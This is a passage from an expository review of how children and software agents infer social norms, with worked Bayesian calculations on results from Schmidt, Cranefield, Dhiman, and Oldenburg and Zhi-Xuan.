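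These results fit Bayesian updating, but a learner who only counted how many characters moved in straight lines would show a similar trend. Duan and colleagues compared their model with one that tracks frequencies, and both predicted people's judgments. When they also allowed for differences between the experimental conditions, the frequency model no longer predicted the judgments reliably. The Bayesian model did better, which is moderate evidence that people do more than count. Its effect had a 96.8% probability of being positive, though the 95% interval (−0.04 to 0.99) just included zero.

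The third experiment compared networks containing norms and desires. Duan and colleagues concluded that people can infer a group's norms independently of what its members want. This agrees with Tan and Ong's case against desire mediation, since people do not seem to need to work out the members' desires first. It fits less well with explaining away, because observers who ignored desires altogether would see a norm even when every member plainly hated the fish.

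### One demonstrator or two

Young children seem to take some account of how many people make a choice when judging whether others will share it. In *When Choices Are Not Personal* (2015), Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues showed preschoolers one or two demonstrators selecting objects. The children took one demonstrator's choices to reflect that person's own preference, but when two demonstrators made the same choice, they expected others of the same kind to share it.

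The children also considered which objects were available. When the chosen objects made up only 18% of those on offer, two demonstrators were unlikely to have picked them by chance. The children extended the preference to an agent of a different kind only in this case. The experiment concerned preferences rather than norms, but the children reasoned from agreement between individuals much as we would expect from Tan and Ong's model.

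*Using Behavioral Consensus to Learn about Social Conventions in Early Childhood* comes closer to comparing many actors with many acts. In its "consensus" condition, a group of Smurfs performed a shared dance, while another condition used repetition instead. Children could then learn a new word from a Smurf who danced differently. Among five- and six-year-olds, 81% accepted the word after the consensus and 29% after the repetition. Among two- and three-year-olds, the figures were 53% and 54%.

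The older children distinguished the two patterns, but there was no sign that the youngest did. This is an indirect test of norm learning, though. The older children were more willing to learn from the Smurf who departed from the group's dance, while a child who thought the dance was compulsory might be expected to be less willing to learn from that Smurf.

### Norms from a single action

In other experiments, children infer a norm after watching one person act once. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, tested 64 three-year-olds. An adult did something new with a set of objects, such as using a suction head to push a block across a board into a gutter. After the child had a turn, a puppet got the block into the gutter by tilting the board instead, and the researchers recorded whether the child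 protested.

For half the children, the adult seemed to recognise the objects and know what to do with them. For the others, the adult seemed to be making up the action on the spot. The adult also either addressed the child directly or worked alone at a separate table, but never said there was a right way to do it.

Children who saw the confident adult protested in an average of 2.47 of the four tasks, compared with 1.13 when the adult was improvising. Whether the adult had addressed them made no difference. A simple preference for the adult's way of doing it, which Schmidt and colleagues considered as an explanation, should have been equally strong in both conditions because the action was the same.

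Children protested in about a quarter of the trials even with the improvising adult. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because Max had made obvious mistakes in the warm-up games, which could have put the children on alert. They also suggest that young children may be "promiscuous normativists", who very readily see norms behind adult actions.

*Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) gives stronger evidence of this. *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms* (Schmidt and Rakoczy, 2023) describes one of the actions, in which a stranger took junk out of a trash bag and pushed a damaged snail shell forward a little with a piece of wood. Three-year-olds copied this pointless act and protested when someone else used the junk differently. They didn't infer a norm if the stranger had marked the action as an accident.

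### Whether the children fit the model

A single action gives the model very little evidence about whether a norm exists. Suppose there are a hundred equally appealing things to do with a shell and a piece of wood. Without a norm, the probability of seeing any particular action is 1 in 100. If there is a norm, it could equally well require any of the hundred as far as the child knows, so the probability is still 1 in 100. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the child learns what the norm would be if there were one, but not whether there is one.

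If a second adult did the same thing, the likelihood ratio would be about 90, because two people would rarely choose the same act out of a hundred by coincidence. That would raise the probability of a norm from 20% to 96%. If the first adult did it again instead, the ratio would be about 0.9, because a personal habit would explain both acts.

So if the three-year-olds are Bayesian learners, most of their confidence in the norm must come from their prior beliefs. Schmidt and Rakoczy suggest that children seem to assume social actions follow norms unless something indicates otherwise, which corresponds to a high prior in the model. The exceptions fit the model well, because an accident isn't an attempt to follow a norm, and someone who is visibly improvising is probably not following an established one.

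A high prior on norms for every kind of action would contradict the finding of Diesendruck and colleagues that preschoolers treat one person's choices as personal. The two results are compatible if children expect norms for how people use objects but not for which objects they like. Schmidt and Rakoczy report that infants make a similar distinction around their first birthday. They expect different people to use tools and words in the same way, but do not expect them to share tastes. The expectation about use could be an overhypothesis, since a child who keeps finding that there is a right way to use spoons, shoes and toothbrushes has reason to expect one for the next unfamiliar object.

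Heyes (2023) is more sceptical in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, arguing that the children had seen one person act once, which is no evidence of a norm, and that their protests may have been only a reaction to something unexpected. The 2011 experiment has one result compatible with this. Children almost never protested in the 20 trials where they had not copied the adult at all, so perhaps they objected when Max departed from what they themselves had just done. However, among children who had copied the adult fully, protests were still more common when the adult had seemed to know the objects (70% of trials against 42%), so their own copying can't explain the whole effect. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) also found that young children conform more to norms than to preferences, which suggests that they treat the two differently.

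Surprise is harder to tell from an understanding of norms in infants. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants’ understanding of social norms*, measured how much 11-month-olds' pupils widened, which is a sign of surprise. The infants were surprised when a group rejected someone who behaved like everyone else, or accepted someone who behaved differently. They seem to connect conformity with approval, which would help them learn from a judge like Casey. But Schmidt and Rakoczy point out that such measures cannot distinguish an expectation about what people will do from one about what they should do.

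Older children can apparently learn a group's norms without changing their own view of what is right. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) briefly introduced children to an unfamiliar neighbourhood. The children inferred how helpful or generous people there were supposed to be, extended this to kinds of behaviour they had not seen, and adjusted their own behaviour to match, but their personal judgments of what people ought to do stayed the same.

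## Identifying norms in a society of software agents

Three-year-olds seem ready to infer a norm from almost anything an adult does with an object. A software agent doesn't expect norms unless its programmers build that in, so it depends more on what it observes. Suppose an agent has to carry goods across a network that other agents already use. Nobody tells it the local rules, but it can watch which routes the others take and whether anyone punishes them. Before 2016, methods for identifying norms mostly learned from either behavior or punishment, but not both.

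### Learning from punishment alone or obedience alone

In Savarimuthu and colleagues' park, agents learn norms from punishment, such as one agent shouting at another for littering. They periodically recheck their norms and may delete one if they no longer see sanctions. This works while some agents litter and others object. But if every agent stops littering, nobody has a reason to shout, so newcomers can't learn the norm and residents may delete it even though they are all following it.

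*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) takes the opposite approach and learns from obedience, using a method first presented at a workshop in 2013. The observer works out what goal another agent is pursuing and lists the other plans that would have achieved it. If the agent avoided a place that another plan would have taken it through, there may be a norm against going there. If agents with that goal always do a certain thing, there may be a norm requiring it. In one example, a norm forbids travellers to pass through London. An observer might suspect this after seeing agents fly from Aberdeen to Paris through other cities when they could have gone through London.

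The basic version works only if nobody breaks a norm. Once any agent has gone to a place, the observer permanently rules out a ban on going there, so a single traveller who changes planes in London would prevent it from identifying the norm. Oren and Meneguzzi also describe a version that counts the evidence for and against each norm and accepts the norm if the ratio is high enough. This tolerates some violations, but Cranefield and colleagues think it needs too much memory for any reasonably large problem. The ratio also doesn't reflect how much evidence there is, since 4 cases for and 2 against give the same ratio as 400 for and 200 against.

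Savarimuthu, Oren and Meneguzzi then worked with Cranefield on the 2016 method, which uses Bayes' rule to combine evidence from obedience and punishment.

### Journeys on a graph

In the 2016 model, agents travel through a graph, a set of points (nodes) with links between them. A node can represent a place or any other state of the world, and a link represents an action that leads from one state to another. Each agent has a starting node and a goal, and its possible plans are the routes between them. The observer knows these plans and sees the route an agent takes and any sanctions along the way, but it can't tell which norm a sanction is for, or whether the agent broke a norm at all.

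Cranefield and colleagues write the candidate norms in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. Three of the six types of norm are obligations and three are prohibitions. In the table, m and n are any two nodes.

| Norm | What it means | When an agent breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| eventually(n) | Visit n at some point | At the end of a trip that missed n |
| never(n) | Do not visit n | On reaching n |
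| next(m, n) | After m, go straight to n | On the step after m |
| not next(m, n) | After m, do not go straight to n | On the step after m |
| eventually(m, n) | After m, visit n at some point | At the end of a trip that missed n |
| never(m, n) | After m, do not visit n again or for the first time | On reaching n |

The observer considers every norm of these types that the graph allows and tracks the odds of each against the null hypothesis of no norms. In the experiments, every candidate starts with odds of 0.5. The exact value doesn't affect which candidates rank highest, because it is the same for all of them.

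The observer evaluates each candidate norm as if it were the only one, so the odds can't be converted into probabilities that add up to one. Two candidates can both be a thousand times more likely than no norm, either because both norms exist or because they predict the same behaviour. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan later used an approximation to learn many norms at once.

### Separate likelihoods for routes and sanctions

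After each trip, the observer multiplies a candidate's odds by two likelihood ratios:

new odds = old odds × P(route | norm) / P(route | no norm) × P(sanctions | route, norm) / P(sanctions | route, no norm)

To calculate the probability of a route, Cranefield and colleagues assume that an agent first decides whether to comply with the norm, which it does with a probability of 0.99. If it complies, it picks at random from the routes that the norm allows. Otherwise, it picks at random from all the routes. If there are K routes and the norm allows k of them, then

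P(route | norm) = 0.99 × 1/k + 0.01 × 1/K for a route the norm allows

P(route | norm) = 0.01 × 1/K for a route that breaks it

With no norm, an agent takes each of the K routes with probability 1/K. This model is simpler than the softmax model of the walkers at the lawn because the agents don't weigh a detour against the penalty for breaking the rule.

The likelihood of the sanctions depends on three more probabilities. Other agents notice a violation with probability 0.99 and punish a noticed violation with probability 0.99. A stray punishment can also occur at any step with probability 0.01, perhaps because another agent is malicious or has its own idea of what is right. The probability of a sanction is therefore 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, after a violation and 0.01 after any other step.

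### Four nodes, worked by hand

The 2016 paper includes a small graph in which an agent has to get from a to d through either b or c. Suppose the observer is considering the norm "never b".

If the norm exists, the probability that an agent goes through c is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × ½ = 0.995. Without the norm it is ½, so the likelihood ratio is 1.99. The probability that the agent goes through b is 0.01 × ½ = 0.005 with the norm and ½ without it, which gives a ratio of 0.01.

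If the agent goes through b, the observer also learns from how others react. A sanction at b has a probability of 0.98 if the norm exists and 0.01 if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 98. The probability of no sanction is about 0.02 if the norm exists and 0.99 if it doesn't, so the ratio is about 0.02. At c, a sanction is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1.

| Trip | Ratio for the route | Ratio for the sanctions | Odds of "never b" multiplied by |
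|---|---|---|---|
| Through c | 1.99 | 1 | 1.99 |
| Through b, no sanction | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Through b, sanction at b | 0.01 | 98 | 0.98 |

After ten trips through c, the odds have risen from 0.5 to about 490. One unpunished trip through b then cuts them to about 0.1, and it would take about 12 more trips through c to restore them. An unpunished trip counts so heavily because, if the norm existed, agents would rarely break it and would rarely escape punishment when they did.

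Seeing an agent punished for going through b does not make a ban on b more likely. A ban makes the trip 100 times less likely but the punishment 98 times more likely, so the two effects almost cancel out. This happens only because Cranefield and colleagues used the same rate, 1%, for ignoring the norm and for stray punishment. If stray punishments were ten times rarer, the punished trip would multiply the odds of a ban by about 10.

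The balance also changes if more agents ignore the norm. If 30% of them do, a punished trip through b multiplies the odds by 29, while a trip through c still multiplies them by 1.7. If all of them ignore it, the routes provide no evidence, but a punished trip multiplies the odds by the full 98. As violations become more common, the observer can therefore go from learning mostly from obedience to learning mostly from punishment.

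### Norms that the observer can't tell apart

On this graph, "never b" is equivalent to "after a, go straight to c". Both norms allow only the route through c, and an agent that goes through b breaks both at the same moment, so every trip changes the odds of both norms by the same amount. "After a, do not go straight to b" and "after a, do not visit b" are also equivalent to "never b" here.

Like "never b", the norm "eventually c" allows only the route through c, but an agent breaks it only on reaching d without having visited c. The timing of a sanction can therefore distinguish the two norms. If other agents punish a traveller at b but not at d, the odds of "never b" hardly change, while the odds of "eventually c" fall to 0.0002 times their previous value. If they punish the traveller only at d, the reverse happens.

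An observer that only travels from a to d doesn't need to know which norm is real, since it would go through c under any of them. The difference would matter on a larger graph where agents can reach b from somewhere else. "Never b" would still forbid them to go there, but "after a, go straight to c" would not.

A more serious problem is that the observer can mistake convenience for a norm. The example assumes that both routes are equally attractive. If the route through c is shorter and 90% of agents would take it anyway, each trip through c should multiply the odds by only 1.11. Ten trips should then multiply them by 2.8, but an observer that wrongly assumes the routes are equally attractive would multiply them by about 970. The model can allow for this by weighting routes differently, though Cranefield and colleagues weighted them equally in their experiments.

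### How well the learner behaved

Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on a random graph with 35 nodes and repeated each experiment 50 times. In *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021), seven of the 1,932 candidate norms were real.

The researchers scored the learner on its behaviour rather than its list of norms, because different norms can have the same effect. Precision is the share of the trips the learner would make that comply with the real norms. Recall is the share of all compliant trips that the learner would be willing to make. Missing real norms lowers precision, and inferring too many norms lowers recall.

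When 1% of agents ignored the norms, recall rose from 43% after one observation to 86% after five and 96% after 20. Precision rose only from 63% to 65% over the same range. The learner quickly stopped avoiding harmless trips, but more than a third of the trips it considered acceptable still broke a real norm. Cranefield's talk *A Bayesian approach to learning norms from observation in multi-agent systems* gives a higher range of compliance for the simulations, with agents complying between 70% and 99% of the time.

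This low precision is surprising, because the learner was meant to be cautious. In these tests it generally followed the 18 candidates with the highest odds, even if some were less likely than no norm. The precision may be low because many of the 18 were equivalent, like the four norms on the small graph, and took places that other real norms could have filled. It is also unclear how much of the 65% came from learning, because Cranefield and colleagues don't report the precision of an agent that ignores norms. Such an agent would have a recall of 100%, and some of its trips would comply by chance.

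In longer tests, with up to 100 observations, precision and recall rose quickly over the first ten and slowly after that. Sanctions made more difference when 30% of agents ignored the norms. They improved precision but lowered recall, perhaps because stray punishments led the learner to avoid harmless trips. This result doesn't match the claim in the paper's conclusion that sanctions substantially improve recall. The number of real norms, from one to seven, had no clear effect.

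### Comparison with the two earlier methods

Cranefield and colleagues also compared their method with the data-mining method of Savarimuthu's group and Oren and Meneguzzi's plan-recognition method. The table shows each method's precision and recall after 20 observations that included sanctions.

| Agents ignoring the norms | Bayesian | Data mining | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65%, 96% | 45%, 5% | 0%, 0% |
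| 30% | 67%, 85% | 5%, 1% | 0%, 0% |
| 60% | 62%, 81% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 100% | 57%, 74% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The Bayesian method did much better at every rate of violation. Even when every agent ignored the norms, the learner could use the sanctions.

Cranefield and colleagues attribute the other methods' poor scores to inferring too many norms, which ruled out trips that were fine. This is plausible for plan recognition, which inferred between 25 and 30 norms. But data mining inferred between 6 and 17 on average, fewer than the 18 that the Bayesian learner used, so it must have done badly because of which norms it inferred rather than how many.

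Plan recognition failed even when almost everyone complied, which is the condition Oren and Meneguzzi had designed it for. They had warned that the method infers many false obligations from few trips, and 20 may be too few. Cranefield and colleagues also set a lenient threshold of 0.5, so the method could accept a norm even with nearly twice as much evidence against it as for it.

Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may not be entirely fair, because the methods differ in the norms they can express and the real norms all belonged to the six types their own method uses. They argue that the results are still valid because they scored behaviour rather than the norms themselves. Scoring behaviour reduces the problem, but a learner whose candidates include every real norm still has an advantage. The simulated agents also chose their routes by the same procedure that the Bayesian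 learner assumed. The results are good evidence that combining the two sources works when the learner's assumptions are right, but they provide little evidence about what happens when those assumptions are wrong.

*Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield, 2020) applies this line of work to international politics, using a large database of political events. Real societies are a harder test because researchers can't list all the plans open to a government, as they can list the routes on a small graph, and have no complete list of the real norms to check the results against.

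### A grammar for norms

The 2016 method needs a finite list of candidate norms. It can't handle norms of unlimited complexity, such as "if a red block has gone to zone 1, and then a green one to zone 2, put the next block in zone 3", because you can always add another condition. Cranefield and Dhiman replaced the list with a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building norms out of smaller parts, with a probability attached to each choice.

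They used it for a simulated robot arm that clears blocks from part of a table. The blocks are red, blue or green, and their shapes are square, circular or triangular. The robot picks up each block and puts it down in one of three zones. A norm may restrict where the blocks go, and the grammar can generate:

- no norm, with a probability of 0.5
- a prohibition on putting a certain kind of block in a certain zone
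- an obligation to put a certain kind of block in a certain zone, possibly after a sequence of earlier moves
- either an obligation or a prohibition together with a permission, which creates an exception to it

The grammar also supplies the prior. The prior probability of a norm is the product of the probabilities of the choices needed to build it, so a norm that needs more choices usually has a lower prior. Cranefield and Dhiman made short sequences of conditions more likely than long ones, and "any colour" more likely than a particular colour.

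Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grammar generates a prohibition with probability 0.25. The prohibition covers any colour with probability 0.4, or one of three specific colours with probability 0.2 each. The same probabilities apply to shapes, and each of the three zones has probability ⅓. The prior probability of "never put any block in zone 1" is then 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 × ⅓, or 1.3%. For "never put a green square in zone 1" it is 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or 0.33%, so the general ban starts out four times as probable as the specific one.

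This way of setting a prior goes back at least to *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008), which used it to explain how people learn categories. The paper's grammar builds definitions from features of objects. In one example, a learner sees nine objects, five of which belong to a category. A simple definition that uses one feature classifies seven of the nine correctly. A more complicated one that uses four features classifies all nine correctly, but the simple definition is tens of thousands of times as probable before the learner sees any objects.

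Which definition ranks highest depends on how often the learner expects an example to be misleading. One-feature definitions ranked highest when Goodman and colleagues set this probability at 37%, and the complicated definition did when they set it at 0.25%. Similarly, when a robot puts a block somewhere unexpected, a learner of norms has to judge whether the robot ignored a simple norm or followed a more complicated one with an exception.

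### What each move tells the observer

To calculate the likelihood of a move, Cranefield and Dhiman count the zones that the norm allows. With no norm, a robot can put a block in any of three zones, so each has a probability of ⅓. A prohibition on one zone leaves two, with a probability of ½ each. An obligation leaves one, with a probability of 1. Multiplying the probabilities of the moves gives the likelihood of a whole task for a robot that complies. As in the 2016 method, the observer then allows for a known share of robots that ignore the norm:

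P(task | norm) = share ignoring × P(task | no norm) + share complying × P(task | norm, complying)

Under this formula, compliance is stronger evidence for a strict norm than for a lenient one. Suppose the observer compares the ban on all blocks in zone 1 with the ban on green squares. When a complying robot puts any block except a green square outside zone 1, the move has probability ½ under the general ban and ⅓ under the specific one. Each such move favours the general ban by a factor of 1.5, and ten of them favour it by a factor of about 58.

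In the playgroup example, the size principle favoured the narrower prohibition because the child saw examples of violations. Here the observer sees mostly compliance, so the principle favours the wider prohibition, which leaves fewer acceptable moves. Whether a learner infers a narrower or wider prohibition may therefore depend on whether it mostly sees people break a rule or keep it.

The prior distinguishes between norms that predict the same behaviour. If an obligation doesn't apply to green triangles, adding a permission to put green triangles in zone 1 doesn't change the predicted behaviour. The longer version has the same likelihood but a lower prior, so the shorter one is more probable.

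### Searching for norms by random walk

The grammar can generate infinitely many norms, so the observer can't keep odds for each of them. Cranefield and Dhiman instead used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that takes a random walk through the possible norms. If the walk is long enough, the share of time it spends at each norm approaches that norm's posterior probability. The version they used, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, works as follows:

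1. Generate a starting norm at random from the grammar.
2. Choose a random part of the current norm, such as a colour, a condition or the whole norm.
3. Use the grammar to generate a replacement for that part, which gives a new norm.
4. Calculate the acceptance ratio r. If r is at least 1, move to the new norm. Otherwise, move to it with probability r or stay at the current one.
5. Record the norm and return to step 2.

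In the basic version, the acceptance ratio is

r = P(observations | new norm) / P(observations | current norm) × size of current norm / size of new norm

where size is the number of parts the sampler could have chosen. The prior doesn't appear in this formula because it has already had its effect in step 3. The grammar proposes simple replacements more often than complicated ones, so counting the prior again would favour them twice.

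For example, suppose the current norm is "never put a green square in zone 1", and the sampler proposes changing "green" to "any colour". If complying robots have moved five squares of other colours and kept them all out of zone 1, r is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so the sampler accepts the change. It would accept the reverse change with a probability of 13%. Accepting a worse norm occasionally is useful because the sampler may have to pass through one to reach a better norm.

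Goodman and colleagues had already used a sampler that replaces random parts of a rule. Cranefield and Dhiman adapted their sampler from *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2019), which uses it to generate short programs that describe data. In one example, the data are airline passenger numbers from 1948 to 1960, which rose steadily and peaked every summer.

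A grammar can generate many norms that have nothing to do with the task, such as a rule about a kind of block the robot never moves. Cranefield and Dhiman also changed the sampler to spend less time on such norms. It reduces a norm's prior to a tenth if the norm explains the observations no better than having no norm.

### The robot experiment

Cranefield and Dhiman first tried the sampler on the travel problem from 2016. When 1% of agents ignored the norms, its precision was 68%, compared with 65% for the earlier odds method, and its recall was 90%, compared with 96%. When 30% ignored them, it did about 7% worse on precision and 5% worse on recall. So the odds method did about as well or better when it had a complete list of candidate norms, but it could not handle the full range of norms in the robot task.

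In that task, the robot had to move five blocks. Under the real norm, after putting a red block in zone 1, the robot had to put the next block in zone 2, except that square blocks could also go in zone 3. The share of tasks in which the robot ignored the norm ranged from 0 to 55%, with three trials at each level. In each trial, the researchers ran ten random walks of 4,800 steps.

When the robot ignored the norm in up to about a quarter of the tasks, the real norm or an equivalent one generally had the highest posterior probability of any the sampler found. This is impressive given how many norms the grammar can generate. When the robot ignored the norm more often, the sampler found neither in some trials, and in some the best explanation was that there was no norm. A robot that often ignores a norm gives the observer little reason to believe in it, so these results aren't necessarily a failure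 of the search.

The researchers also tested how an agent would behave if it followed the norm that the sampler had visited most often. Precision was 92% and recall was 97% when the robot always complied, compared with 82% and 94% when it ignored the norm in 55% of tasks. However, the norm was easy to follow by accident, because it applied only after a red block had gone to zone 1. If one of the five blocks was red, for instance, an agent that placed every block at random would comply at least 82% of the time. Finding the exact norm is therefore better evidence for the method than these scores are. But the experiment used only one norm, so it can't show which norms are harder to find.

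Cranefield and Dhiman also checked whether the random walks had been long enough. They used a statistic that compares variation between walks with variation within each walk and should fall towards 1 as the walks start to agree. Instead, it rose from 1.05 to 1.24 on average, so the time the sampler spent at each norm was not a reliable estimate of that norm's probability.

The sampler could still help find good candidates, because the observer can calculate the prior and likelihood of each norm the sampler visits and choose the one with the highest product. The observer then has the best norm found, but doesn't know how probable it is compared with all the others. The sampler also processes observations in a batch, while the 2016 learner can update its odds after every trip. Cranefield and Dhiman suggest adapting the sampler to learn incrementally.

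The grammar can generate infinitely many norms, but they all concern the colour, shape and position of blocks. Cranefield and Dhiman loosely based the task on earlier work in which a robot learned who owned which objects, but their grammar cannot refer to owners. If the real norm were "do not move other people's blocks", the sampler could never find it. Someone would have to add ownership to the grammar or get candidate norms from another source, such as a language model.

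## Learning rules while acting in a Markov game

Cranefield and colleagues' agents watch others first and act later. A newcomer usually has to do both at once, because it needs to eat and get around before it knows the rules. Other newcomers may also be learning from what it does. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan study this situation in a simulated commons, where agents gather apples, clean a river and learn norms from one another's behaviour.

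### Adding norms to a Markov game

A Markov game is a mathematical model of several agents acting in the same world. At each time step, the world is in some state and every agent chooses an action. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and the actions. Each agent also has a reward function, which scores each step by that agent's desires. Agents try to collect as much reward as they can over time, and later rewards count for less.

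Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add two things to this. Each agent has beliefs about which norms are in force, meaning that all the agents comply with them nearly all the time. It also has a cost for breaking each norm, which it subtracts from its reward in proportion to its belief:

reward with norms = own reward − Σ P(norm | history) × cost of norm × violation

The sum runs over the candidate norms, and "violation" is 1 if the agent has broken the norm and 0 if it hasn't. Suppose an apple is worth 1 unit, the penalty for breaking a norm is 1 unit, and an agent is 60% sure that it may not take apples from other agents' land. The expected penalty for taking one is 0.6 units, so the agent still expects a net gain of 0.4 units.

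In this framework, a belief in a norm is only a belief about how others behave. The "should" comes from the cost, which the programmer sets. Agents don't have to expect anything of each other or disapprove of each other.

One prohibition in the simulation forbids agents from moving onto a square that contains apples and belongs to someone else. One obligation requires a cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. The norms in the 2016 travel model could require a visit "at some point" but had no deadlines.

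### The apples and the river

The simulated world is based on Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of environments for testing groups of agents. Apples grow back faster when there are more apples around them. A nearby river gradually fills with dirt, which slows their regrowth unless an agent cleans the river. An agent gains 1 unit for eating an apple and loses 0.01 for each action. Everyone benefits if the river is clean and some apples stay on the trees, but each agent would rather leave this to the others.

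Colours mark each agent's territory, though nothing physically stops an agent from entering another's. Each agent also looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an egalitarian, and some norms apply to only one of these types. Cleaners have to clean the river, for example, and farmers have to pay their cleaners in apples.

The learner starts with a list of 68 candidate norms (31 prohibitions and 37 obligations), which the researchers generated by combining features of the environment. Some would make sense in a real orchard, such as leaving an apple alone if there are few others around it, but others would not, such as never moving while facing north. Each candidate starts with a probability of 5%.

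### How the agents plan

An obligation can take many steps to carry out, so planning for every possible obligation in advance would be very slow. The agents instead switch between two modes. In reward-oriented planning, an agent looks for apples and counts the penalty for breaking prohibitions, but ignores obligations. When something triggers an obligation, the agent switches to obligation-oriented planning, where its goal is the required result, worth 1 unit. It still counts the penalties for its actions and for any prohibitions it breaks. If several obligations are waiting, it deals with them in the order they arose.

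In both modes, the agent uses a model of the world to look up to 20 steps ahead. The split makes planning manageable but makes the agents shortsighted about their duties. For example, a farmer gathering apples won't stay near its cleaner even if a payment will soon be due.

So far this assumes that the agent knows the norms. An uncertain agent could weigh each cost by its belief, as in the formula above, but doing this for every possible set of norms would take too long. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use two shortcuts:

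- With thresholding, the agent complies fully with every norm that it considers at least 95% likely and ignores the rest.
- With sampling, the agent picks a random set of norms according to their probabilities, follows that set for 10 or 15 steps, and then picks again. It follows a norm that it considers 40% likely about 40% of the time.

Thresholding is steadier than sampling, which leads agents to try out norms they are unsure about. Before it has seen anything, a sampling agent follows 68 × 0.05 = 3.4 norms on average and has only a 3% chance of following none.

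### From plans to beliefs

The agents also use their planner to interpret what others do, which is a form of inverse planning. If Q(a) is the planned value of action a for an agent that follows a certain norm, the learner assumes that

P(a | norm) ∝ exp(Q(a))

This is softmax choice with β = 1. Actions that break the norm have lower values, so the learner expects to see them less often.

Suppose an agent is standing next to an apple on someone else's land and can either take it, for a reward of 1 unit, or do something else, for a reward of 0. Without a norm, the agent takes the apple with probability 0.73 and leaves it with probability 0.27. If a norm forbids taking the apple and breaking it subtracts 1 unit, both options are worth 0 and each has probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio for the norm is therefore 0.5/0.27, or about 1.9, if the agent leaves the apple, and 0.5/0.73, or about 0.7,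 if the agent takes it.

Raising belief in a norm from 5% to the 95% threshold requires a 361-fold increase in its odds, and ten untouched apples are enough to produce it. A learner that watches three agents for 300 steps sees 900 actions, which gives it many chances to learn a prohibition that comes up often. A violation lowers its belief in the norm only a little, because the penalty for breaking the norm is no greater than the value of the apple, and the learner expects even agents who know the norm to take some apples.

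The calculation assumes that agents see everything the others do. Each agent also assumes that the others know the norms for certain, which is false in many of the experiments because the others are learning too.

### Scoring each norm separately

With 68 candidates, there are 2⁶⁸ possible sets of norms, or about 300 billion billion. An exact Bayesian learner would have to update the probability of every set:

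P(set | actions) ∝ P(actions | set) × P(set)

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use a mean-field approximation, which treats the probability of a set as the product of separate probabilities for the individual norms. The learner can then update each norm alone:

new P(norm) ∝ P(actions | only this norm) × old P(norm)

This reduces the work to 68 small updates. The drawback is that one norm can no longer explain away another.

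Suppose that rules A and B predict the same behaviour, and that this behaviour is 1,000 times more probable if at least one of them is in force than if neither is. Each rule has an independent prior probability of 0.05. The exact calculation follows.

| Rules in force | Prior | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0.9 | 1% |
| Only A | 0.0475 | 47.5 | 48% |
| Only B | 0.0475 | 47.5 | 48% |
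| Both | 0.0025 | 2.5 | 3% |

The learner should be 99% sure that there is at least one rule, but it has no way to tell which. The probability of A is the sum of "only A" and "both", or 0.51, and B has the same probability. If the learner scores A separately, it gets

0.05 × 1,000 / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95) = 0.98

and it gets 0.98 for B too. It accepts both rules, although the chance that both are in force is only 3%.

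The candidate list contains many such overlaps, including seven versions of the cleaner's duty, which apply when the river is more than 30%, 35%, 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% or 60% dirty. A cleaner who always keeps the dirt below 30% complies with all seven. If seven rules fit the evidence equally well in the example above, the exact probability of each would be 17%, but scoring them separately would still give each one 98%.

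Exact inference would cause a different problem for an agent that follows only norms it is at least 95% sure of. Neither A nor B would reach 95%, so the agent would follow neither, even though it would be 99% sure that at least one was in force. An agent with exact beliefs would need to calculate the probability that an action breaks any norm, instead of judging each norm separately.

### What the learner picked up in 300 steps

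In their first experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan placed one learner among three experienced agents (a cleaner, a farmer and an egalitarian) who were certain of the norms. The main condition had five norms (two prohibitions and three obligations). The learner used thresholding. Each condition had 13 runs of 300 steps.

The learner acquired most of the five norms, including some that rarely came up, but it also acquired many that didn't exist. The table shows precision and recall for the norms it considered at least 95% likely. The last column gives a rough count, calculated from the other figures, of the false norms it had accepted by the end.

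| Real norms | Precision and recall after 75 steps | Precision and recall after 300 steps | False norms after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15, 0.09 | 0.06, 0.57 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.19, 0.27 | 0.12, 0.82 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.24, 0.37 | 0.18, 0.83 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.35, 0.36 | 0.22, 0.83 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.47, 0.25 | 0.32, 0.83 | 9 |

With five real norms, more evidence raised recall from 0.25 to 0.83 but lowered precision from 0.47 to 0.32. The learner identified more of the real norms, but a smaller share of the norms it inferred were real.

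The reported precision is also 0 when there were no real norms. This doesn't show whether the learner inferred any false norms, since a learner that inferred nothing might also score 0. It probably did, because it accepted around nine false norms when there was just one real one.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute the low precision partly to overlapping norms and partly to the learner mistaking facts about the environment for norms. The second cause seems to explain much of the problem. If overlap with the real norms were the main cause, the learner should infer many more false norms when there are five real norms than when there is one, and it doesn't.

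### Accidental compliance and failed payments

The learner often concluded, for example, that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% dirty. In fact, the river seldom got that dirty, because the cleaner kept cleaning it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

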